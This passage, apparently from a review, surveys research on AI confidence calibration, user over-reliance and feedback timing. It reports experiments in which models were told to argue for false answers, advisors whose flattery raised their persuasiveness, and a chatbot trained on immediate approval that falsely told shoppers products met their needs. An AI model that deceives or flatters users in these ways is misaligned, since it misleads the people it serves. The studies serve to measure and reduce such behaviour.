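Stating higher confidence raises the reward for an answer that is better than average and lowers it for one that is worse. If the average score is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 with a stated confidence of 90% and 1.4 with 20%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 with 90% and 0.6 with 20%.

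Both methods reduced the expected calibration error of two small models compared with ordinary PPO. Researchers compute this error by grouping answers by stated confidence, measuring the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. On a set of school mathematics problems, PPO-M lowered the calibration error of Llama 3 8B by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Training on prompts that asked for confidence worked less well without the reward correction, so the correction itself helped.

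Neither method requires anyone to know the correct answers. This makes them easier to use, but they teach a model to be confident about what raters approve of. In the loan example, the reward model scored the wrong answer a point above the right one, so both methods would encourage the model to state high confidence in it. The PPO-C formula also gives the model no reason to state 70% rather than 100%, because the reward is linear in s and its maximum is therefore always at one end of the scale.

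When developers can check answers, a reward based on the Brier score solves both problems. This score is the squared difference between the stated probability, p, and the result, y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

(p − y)²

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Its average penalty is 0.30 if it states 100% confidence, 0.25 if it states 50%, and 0.21 if it states 70%. Stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty.

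The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The developer can prevent this by adding a point for each correct answer. If a model has probability q of being right and states q as its confidence, its average total reward is then q², so its reward is highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right and states its real confidence in it. This requires someone to check whether the answer is right, which is difficult for much of the advice that people seek.

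These methods adjust numerical confidence, but most users read words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a review of how language models communicate risk, reports that Eikema and colleagues' Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (2025), extra training that adjusts the wording directly, made models' hedges better calibrated.

### Whether newer models still overstate their confidence

Many models express too much confidence, but the differences between models are now large. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on hard questions, where users most needed a warning, and underconfident on easy ones.

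In one of the tests, models had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and give the chance that the guess was close. Official life tables give the true chance. When guesses had to fall within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Across all versions of the task, however, models built to reason at length before answering had a stated confidence of 53.5% and a score of 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for ordinary chat models.

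In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was one of Google's newest models.

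More recent models also differ in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six of them on 41 questions about a collection of financial documents, asking each question three times. GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers. Its confidence in these answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's most confident answers were almost perfectly calibrated when it had only the relevant documents, and slightly overconfident when it had to search among irrelevant ones. The automatic grading sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their format, which would make models look more overconfident than they are. With provisional corrections, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80% fell from 72% to about 50%.

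All three studies asked models for a number, which users rarely do. A model may give a reasonable estimate on request and still leave it out of an ordinary answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports this in a puzzle where a person described a piece and an AI had to find it among 24 similar ones. When the researchers separately asked models how likely each piece was to be correct, their estimates became less certain as the descriptions became vaguer. During the task, however, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in only 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 in 16.7%.

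### Whether better wording improves users' decisions

Poelitz and colleagues then showed recorded turns from the puzzle to 210 people, who judged whether the AI had placed the right piece. Most participants couldn't see the board. When they read the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and did no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones. Other participants read messages to which the researchers had added a precise description of the piece, and a hedge on moves the researchers knew to be wrong. This group accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the right ones, and detected errors about as well as people who could see the board.

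This is close to the best that hedges could do here, because no deployed model can reliably identify which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, people's decisions did not improve. That uncertainty was a weak signal of error. Given one right and one wrong move, the model was more uncertain about the wrong one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants took the hedges seriously anyway, as in the third row of the invented example above. Their choices had no effect on the recorded game, though, and people with something at stake might have checked more carefully.

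Showing people where an AI system is uncertain can also make them rely on it more, even though the purpose is to make them more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on decisions made with AI help. Marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertainty about the relations between statements did not increase agreement, but people followed fewer links and made fewer web searches, apparently using the marks as a substitute for checking.

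## Whether users learn when to rely on a model

The wording of an answer gives users only a weak warning of errors, but they might also learn from experience. Someone who uses the same assistant every day could notice that it does well on recipes and badly on tax law. To learn this, they have to find out which answers were right, and asking the same model isn't a reliable way to do that.

Users can sometimes judge answers from their own knowledge. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the user would be right with probability a, the model is right with probability p, and their errors are unrelated. They then agree with probability:

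a · p + (1 − a) · (1 − p)

A user who is right 80% of the time will agree on 74% of questions with a model that is right 90% of the time, and on only 50% with a model that is right half the time. Frequent disagreement is therefore a warning that the model may be unreliable. But a user who is right only half the time will agree with any model on 50% of questions, however accurate the model is. People often ask a model about things they don't know, where agreement is least useful for judging it.

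### Five conversations with an advisor

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people adjust to an advisor's accuracy. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. It goes down, but only 19% of people in a preliminary test knew this. Participants got about half the questions right, so their own knowledge was little help in judging the advisor.

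Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first two experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, its assigned answer was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to its answer.

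The 123 students in the first experiment saw the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. The fifth question was one they had felt unsure about. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to see the right answers or not. This time the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who switched after a conversation.

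| Experiment | Right answers shown | Advisor previously always right | Advisor previously right half the time | Advisor previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsure of fifth answer) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (unsure of fifth answer) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (sure of fifth answer, and right) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (sure of fifth answer, and right) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

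Students who saw the right answers relied less on the bad advisor after only four conversations. Students who didn't see the answers followed both advisors about equally, the bad one 48% of the time and the good one 38%. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that they preferred the bad advisor.

Even with the right answers, students in the first experiment followed the always-wrong advisor 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure, but 61% is significantly higher. The students followed this advisor even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

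Learning that an advisor is usually right can also do harm. In the third experiment, 67% of the students who had seen the good advisor proved right four times gave up a correct answer for the advisor's wrong one, compared with 38% without that proof. The students had correctly learned that the advisor was usually right, but they could not tell from its record that this particular answer was wrong.

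A user therefore needs to know where a model makes errors as well as how many it makes. An assistant might answer 100 questions, 20 of them about tax, and get ten wrong. If eight of those errors are on tax questions, 40% of the tax answers are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the others. A user who learns this can check the tax answers and accept most of the rest. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how much to trust an advisor overall, which is easier than learning when to trust it.

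### Noticing errors without doubting the advisor

Students who never saw the right answers still resisted some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, they switched answers 83% of the time when the always-right advisor disagreed with them and 53% of the time when the always-wrong one did. By the fifth conversation, they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

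Confidence helped people resist falsehoods. Across the four experiments, AI advisors were only about one percentage point more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood when participants were 50% confident, but about 17 points more persuasive when participants were 90% confident. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence also helped people hold on to many wrong answers.

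Some false claims are hard to defend. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine. When the researchers told the AI to argue for day five, it gave up in 54% of conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions it never gave up, so users can't count on the AI to abandon a wrong argument when they challenge it.

### Hints, human advisors and flattery

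Half the students in the third experiment saw only a line from "the LLM Assistant" that named one answer as correct, while the others talked to the AI. The AI's final answer was always wrong. Students who talked to it switched to that answer 42% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw only the line.

Seeing the right answers also affected students' trust in these hints. Students who saw the answers followed the final hint 25% of the time if the earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong, compared with 19% and 16% without the answers. Jones and colleagues therefore think that people may learn whether an advisor's answer is a good sign of the truth without forming any personal bond with the advisor. Conversation makes advice more persuasive whether or not the advisor has earned trust.

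In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone saw the right answers. Across all five rounds, 83% of the final answers from people advised by GPT-5 matched the answer it argued for. With human advisors, 65% matched.

The researchers did not tell participants whether their advisor was a person or an AI. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, but those who talked to a person could only guess. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people. The human advisors were ordinary participants who often didn't know the answer, so the result doesn't show that people would trust an AI more than their doctor or accountant.

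Participants already trusted the AI in the first round, switching to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time when it disagreed with them. In the last round, they switched 55% of the time if it had been right only half the time, and 90% of the time if it had always been right, which was not a significant increase from the first round. New users may therefore rely heavily on a model before they have evidence that it is accurate, and may keep doing so unless they find out about its errors.

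Flattery may add to this reliance. Jones and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. AI advisors that flattered the participant in their first message had about 2.5 times the odds of persuading them, after the researchers accounted for how the participant had begun. Odds 2.5 times as high would raise a 60% success rate to 79%. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the figure may partly reflect which participants the AI flattered. Training on users' approval can teach models to flatter. Flattery isn't necessary for persuasion, though. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, and still persuaded most of them.

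These experiments probably overstate how easily an ordinary assistant misleads people. The advisors were instructed to persuade participants of assigned positions. The participants earned nothing extra for a right answer, and people with money or health at stake might check more carefully. The experiments on questions without right answers involved only students at one American university, so older adults might not do as badly.

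Five short conversations in one sitting are also very different from months of use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. They report that several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation. Behaviour can change over several days, but people can't tell which advice was good from more contact alone.

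### Whether people and AI do better together when people see outcomes

A larger body of research suggests that people use AI advice better when they can learn from results. Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these studies and found that most had given participants little chance to learn. The typical study had a single session with about 30 tasks and no practice. Only ten gave participants feedback, such as the correct answers.

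Berger and colleagues measured, in standard deviations, how much better or worse the combination did than the stronger partner alone. A positive number means working together helped.

| Studies | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Outcome feedback made the largest difference where the AI explained its answers, and no clear difference where it didn't. When people don't see outcomes, an explanation may make bad advice more persuasive, as conversation did for the students. Seeing outcomes may help people learn which explanations to trust.

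The evidence is still tentative. The estimate of 0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no benefit. None of the studies varied outcome feedback while keeping everything else the same, so those with feedback may have used easier tasks or more suitable AI systems. However, Berger and colleagues found the same general pattern after accounting for the characteristics recorded in the earlier analysis.

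In three studies that recorded each decision, people gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals. This supports the idea that learning explains at least part of the difference.

Berger and colleagues conclude that research underestimates what people and AI can achieve together. That is plausible for work with quick, clear results. But if everyday users rarely see such results, the less encouraging studies describe their situation better.

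### What correcting a model does to the person who corrects it

Users can also look for errors themselves and correct them. This makes them pay attention to mistakes, but it may not teach them how often mistakes occur.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes an experiment in which 153 people looked at 90 photographs in three rounds. The researchers had prepared boxes around the human faces beforehand, but presented them as the work of a system. Everyone marked whether the boxes were right. Some also added missing boxes and deleted wrong ones, believing that the system would learn from this between rounds. The accuracy of the boxes either rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%.

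People who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less than people who only marked errors did, even when accuracy rose. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Correcting an error takes longer than approving a good result, so the people making corrections may have remembered the errors. They still noticed whether the system was getting better or worse.

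*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three follow-up experiments in which the system's accuracy stayed at 80%. The first used the faces again, with 107 people, and reused some of the 2020 data. Whether people believed the system was learning made no clear difference. Those who corrected boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse, but their trust and estimates of its accuracy were not significantly lower. The abstract reports that both fell, even when the system improved, but the evidence for that comes from the 2020 experiment.

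The other two experiments involved 144 crowd workers and 94 students. A program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants only reviewed the results, some corrected the subject, and some also chose better words. These differences didn't affect participants' trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy.

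In all three experiments, people's impressions changed over time although the system did not. They thought the face detector was getting worse and the text program was getting better. The researchers suggest that correcting the face detector feels like repairing a faulty system, while choosing words feels like adapting the text program to one's own thinking. But the text program also explained its decisions, which could account for the difference.

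Correcting a wrong date in a chatbot's answer is more like correcting a face, while asking for a warmer tone is more like choosing words. Users who mostly correct errors like this may come to trust the model too little. The study participants had to give feedback on every item, though, and most users give it only when they choose to.

### Information that helps users check an answer

When users can't see the outcome, a tool may help them compare the answer with something they understand. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested this with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Participants saw 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations. Half of the translations were unsafe to share without a bilingual person's review. Participants decided whether each translation was good enough to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour,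 then decided again after seeing one of four kinds of information about its quality.

Over-reliance here is the share of all decisions that users changed from correct to wrong, and under-reliance is the share that users got wrong at first and did not correct.

| Information shown | Correct final decisions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
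| A language model's written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| The Spanish translated back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Questions answered from the original and from the back-translation | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

All except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The table of questions and answers worked best, although it was not significantly better than the back-translation alone. For example, if one answer gives an isolation period of 14 days and the other gives four, a user can see the problem without knowing Spanish. The highlights were in the Spanish text, so participants could do little with them.

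The written assessment led to the most over-reliance, probably because participants had to trust a second model's verdict. They still rated it as helpful as the back-translation and the table, at 4.39 out of 5. The over-reliance fits Google DeepMind's finding that quotations helped raters more reliably than an AI's verdict did.

These tools also depend on AI. A back-translation can introduce an error or hide one in the Spanish. Ki and colleagues used artificially altered translations, whose errors may be easier to expose than natural ones. Even with help, people generally recognised good translations more often than bad ones.

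### Which uses let people learn

Berger and colleagues point out that people learn best from accurate, timely feedback and struggle when it is noisy or late. Common uses of language models differ greatly in how accurate and timely the user's feedback is.

| Use | What the user may find out | Why it may not reveal an error |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether the program runs and gives the expected result | A few tests can miss a fault |
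| Diet or health | Whether weight or symptoms change | Changes take time and have other causes |
| Job applications or business | Whether an employer or customer says yes | The advice is one influence among many |
| Relationships | How the other person reacts | Nobody sees how another approach would have gone |
| History | Often nothing, unless the user checks a source | A false account can remain convincing indefinitely |

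Programmers get the best feedback on when to rely on a model, because a crash shows that something is wrong regardless of how the model described the code. But evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment ran programs that passed all their tests and were still wrong. Programmers can therefore learn quickly about obvious failures and still be too trusting about rare ones.

The shop owner gets much worse feedback. Sales may fall short of the 6% projection after a year or two, but the owner could blame a new competitor or a weak economy. Even if they suspect the projection, they may never discover that the assistant averaged the growth figures incorrectly.

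Users also learn more slowly when a model is good, because its errors are rare. Suppose a user wants to know whether an assistant is right 95% or 85% of the time. In 20 answers with known outcomes, it would make one error on average at 95% and three at 85%. The chance of it making no errors is 36% at 95% and 4% at 85%. Twenty correct answers in a row are therefore good evidence, though not proof, that the assistant is right 95% of the time.

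A programmer might learn the outcomes of 20 answers in an afternoon. Someone who asks one health question a month and learns the outcome of every fifth answer would need more than eight years to learn that many, and the developer would probably have replaced the model many times by then.

Users can get evidence sooner by checking some answers against an independent source, including answers that look right. If they check only the suspicious ones, they will miss convincing errors and may misjudge how often the model is wrong. The checks should also cover the subjects users ask about, since a good record on code is weak evidence that a model gives good advice on a marriage.

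## Whether the answers people approve of help them

The shop owner gave a thumbs-up to the answer that led to a bad loan. The owner was both the user and the rater, so recruiting raters who are more like users would not have prevented the mistake. The owner judged the answer on reading it, but its value depended on sales over the next five years. To find out how often people approve of answers that turn out badly for them, researchers have to record what people think of an answer and then what happens when they use it.

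### Choosing a plan and then using one

For *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) built a website called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 mathematics and trivia questions with the help of step-by-step plans written by language models. If the question was where the first tsar was born, for example, the first step might be to find out who the first tsar was. Each question had two plans, and neither contained the answer.

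Participants saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. The website then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice. They followed it one step at a time, using a calculator for mathematics or a web search for trivia, and had three minutes to find the answer. The experiment produced 5,584 comparisons between plans and 4,388 records of people using a plan.

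A plan's success rate depends partly on who happened to receive it. Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would already know the answer the second time. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. An item here is a question combined with one of its plans. The probability of a correct answer is:

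P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ · (θ − β)))

θ is the person's skill, which the method infers from their results on all the questions they tried. β is the difficulty of the item, and γ sets how strongly success depends on skill. Both plans for a question share the same question, so a difference in β between them reflects the plans.

Suppose γ is 1 for both plans. People with a skill of 1 try plan A and succeed 73% of the time, while people with a skill of −0.5 try plan B and succeed 62% of the time. The formula gives plan A a difficulty of 0 and plan B a difficulty of −1, so a person with a skill of 0 would succeed 50% of the time with A and 73% with B. Plan B is therefore more helpful, even though the people who tried it succeeded less often.

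The researchers' model also includes how long people took to reach correct answers. It excludes the time spent on wrong ones, since a long failed attempt could mean that the plan was confusing or that the person was persistent.

### How well preferences predicted help

Balepur and colleagues then checked how often different signals picked out the more helpful plan in each pair. They tested the participants' preferences, GPT-4o's preferences, six reward models, and the success of an AI agent that carried out the plans.

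| Signal | Correct on mathematics | Correct on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's preference | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent using the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Scores from six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

Guessing would be right half the time, and every signal was right less than 63% of the time. With about 150 questions in each subject, a result within eight points of 50% could easily be due to chance, so the participants' preferences may have been no better than guessing. The reward models matched those preferences somewhat better, in 53% to 67% of pairs, as expected from their training.

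These percentages probably make the signals look worse than they are, because the researchers' verdict on which plan was more helpful is itself uncertain. Only about seven people used each plan. If 80% of people would succeed with one plan and 60% with the other, and seven people tried each, the better plan would come out ahead only about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Even a perfect judge of plans would then score 79%. (The recorded times add some information, which the calculation leaves out.)

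Another comparison avoids this problem and gives stronger evidence, because it doesn't require a verdict on each plan. The website assigned plans at random, so some people received the plan they had chosen and others the one they had rejected. Their accuracy and speed rarely differed. Giving each participant their favourite plan would therefore have helped very little, which counts against the idea that people know what helps them personally and only the majority vote goes wrong.

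### Why people chose the wrong plan

Participants preferred plans with fewer steps. They also preferred plans that repeated words from the question in trivia, and plans with less varied wording in mathematics, perhaps because the uniform wording made the plans look well organised. Five such features together explained about 12% of the variation in preferences in mathematics and 14% in trivia. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness in mathematics and about 5% in trivia. Shorter plans did help more in trivia, however, so the preference for them was partly justified.

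The researchers also read all 129 cases in which most participants had preferred the less helpful plan. In one, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each game, and participants had to work out how many three-pointers the player averaged per game. Most preferred a plan that subtracts 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-pointers from the total, divides the remaining 135 by three to get 45 three-pointers, and divides that by 15 to get three per game. The other plan starts with 23 points per game, subtracts four and ten, and divides the remaining nine by three. Both methods are correct, but 30% of participants got the right answer with the first plan and 100% with the second, perhaps because people make fewer mistakes with smaller numbers.

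Participants could not have foreseen some problems by reading the plans. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan told people to look for his "major films" and another asked for his "biggest box office hit". Participants preferred the second, but when they used it, the search tool sent five of them to an irrelevant page about the film *John Carter*.

Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts that used the least helpful plans. Most failures, by both people and the AI agent, came from carrying out a correct step badly. A program that checks whether each step is correct would therefore miss much of what makes a plan unhelpful.

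The participants judged plans for questions they had not yet tried, but someone who asks for help with a familiar job can probably better predict what will work. All the questions also had short, definite answers, which made the outcome easy to measure but made the questions unlike requests for advice.

### What programmers accept and what saves them time

Programmers can test an answer within seconds, so the answers they prefer might more closely match the ones that help them. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete short coding tasks. Some worked alone, and the others had help from one of seven models. The models either suggested code as people typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers measured preference by how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from a reply, which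 companies can also record easily.

People without help took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table combines the autocomplete and chat versions of three models, except where noted.

| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
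| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Programmers liked the larger CodeLlama model least, although they finished tasks about a minute faster with it than people did without help. They complained that its suggestions often had little to do with their existing code. Its chat replies also took about ten seconds to appear, twice as long as replies from the other two models. The delay annoyed people but didn't noticeably affect their results.

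The study had only 25 to 35 people for each version of a model, so the ranking is uncertain. Only GPT-3.5 saved people a statistically significant amount of time, and no model led to a statistically significant increase in the number of tasks they completed. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance. The results are therefore better evidence that acceptance is an unreliable measure of productivity than that programmers systematically prefer worse models.

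Mozannar and colleagues also tracked whether accepted suggestions were still in the programmer's code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama model stayed in the code more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama model. This pattern matches the time savings better than the acceptance rates do. People sometimes accept code to read it more carefully and then delete it, so a model's developer can better judge whether a suggestion was useful by waiting even a minute before counting it.

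### Medical advice that is right but doesn't help

A model can also give good answers to a well-described problem and still not help the person who has it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants imagined having a set of symptoms described to them. They then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each talked to one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the NHS's. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

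When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

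Part of the loss occurred before the model answered. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Across all the conversations, the models named a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 94.9% when given the full description.

Roughly half or more of the participants whose model had named a relevant condition still did not include one in their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users named in their final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but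 one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues compared the quality of the models' answers with outcomes and did not ask people to choose between replies. But their results suggest that a rater's approval could mislead in medicine, because someone who compares two replies to a complete description of a case has no reason to reward the model that would have asked about a missing symptom.

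The experiment took place in 2024, and newer models have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether that would help users or just widen the gap between what models can do alone and what people achieve with them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) notes that most tests begin after someone has turned a patient's complaint into an orderly case, and calls this missing stage the preformulation gap. Doctors do this work when they take a patient's history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

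*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) measured lay approval of medical answers more directly, by having ten laypeople and five doctors rate chatbots' replies to questions like those patients ask. The laypeople rated all the chatbots favourably and almost equally. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors rated those answers more accurate and complete. But they tended to trust Gemini's answers more when doctors rated them more accurate. With so few raters, neither pattern is certain.

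### Asking for the rating after the outcome

If people judge answers badly because they can't foresee the outcome, a developer could show them the outcome first and then collect their judgment, which is called hindsight feedback. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people act on bad advice to collect ratings would be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulate the outcomes in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), which was published in *Findings of the ACL* in July 2026.

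They trained chatbots to give advice in three settings, which were shopping in an online marketplace, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. In each conversation there are three options with a price and eight other features. The chatbot can see all the features, but the user has to ask about them. Training then goes through the following steps:

1. The chatbot answers a simulated user, who has a requirement such as a television with 8K resolution.
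2. The simulated user reasons about the answer and picks one of the options, or none.
3. A world model, a language model that predicts what happens next, simulates the outcome, such as whether the television met the requirement.
4. An LLM judge compares two such experiences, including the outcomes, and chooses the better one. This gives a preference label.
5. The developers train the chatbot on these labels, either with DPO or with a reward model and PPO.

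For the comparison with ordinary RLHF, the judge chose before seeing any outcome. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B served as the user, the world model and the judge, so neither kind of training used human labels. Each setting had 10,000 training comparisons.

Liang and colleagues explain the difference with two averages. In simplified notation, they are:

Foresight value = E[U(s, a)], with s drawn from b(s | answer)

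Hindsight value = E[U(s, a)], with s drawn from P(s)

U is how well things turn out for the user, s is the true state of the world, and a is what the user does. b is what the user believes about the world after reading the answer, and P is the world model's estimate, which does not depend on the conversation. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision.

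### The marketplace case

In one of the shopping examples, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three on offer had that resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that options A and C were 8K, while the one trained with hindsight said that none of them were.

The researchers scored such decisions 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought something that didn't meet the requirement. If the purchase was suitable, the score was the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 would therefore get 0.8.

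The timing of the judgment changes the label, as in this invented example. Suppose the false answer leaves the customer 95% sure that option A is 8K and the cheapest suitable choice. The customer then expects a value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9.

| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Expected value before the outcome | Value after the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A is 8K (false) | Buys A | 0.9 | −1 |
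| No option is 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

If judges choose between the answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with these values as scores, 71% will prefer the false answer before the outcome and 27% will prefer it afterwards. Training on the earlier labels makes false claims more common, while training on the later ones makes them rarer.

The actual training runs followed this pattern. When models were trained on immediate feedback in the marketplace, simulated users grew steadily more satisfied while the true value of their decisions fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Both satisfaction and true value rose with hindsight feedback. The same difference appeared when the models gave advice on restaurants and courses.

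### What real shoppers thought before and after

To check this with people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants for ten shopping scenarios. Each participant had a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The chatbots' answers came from two versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained with DPO on one of the two kinds of feedback.

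| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to choose between them. Ratings of the first chatbot dropped by more than a point once people learned what they had bought. Only the hindsight-trained chatbot's immediate ratings correlated significantly with the true value of people's decisions, apparently because honest answers made people's first impressions more informative.

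Participants spent no real money, and they had to rely on the chatbot for facts that a real shop usually prints on the product page, which makes false claims unusually effective. Customers who bought nothing received no further information, so if a chatbot wrongly told them that no product was suitable, they could not find out. In simulation, the researchers also tried a version that revealed the full information, and satisfaction and true value rose together there too.

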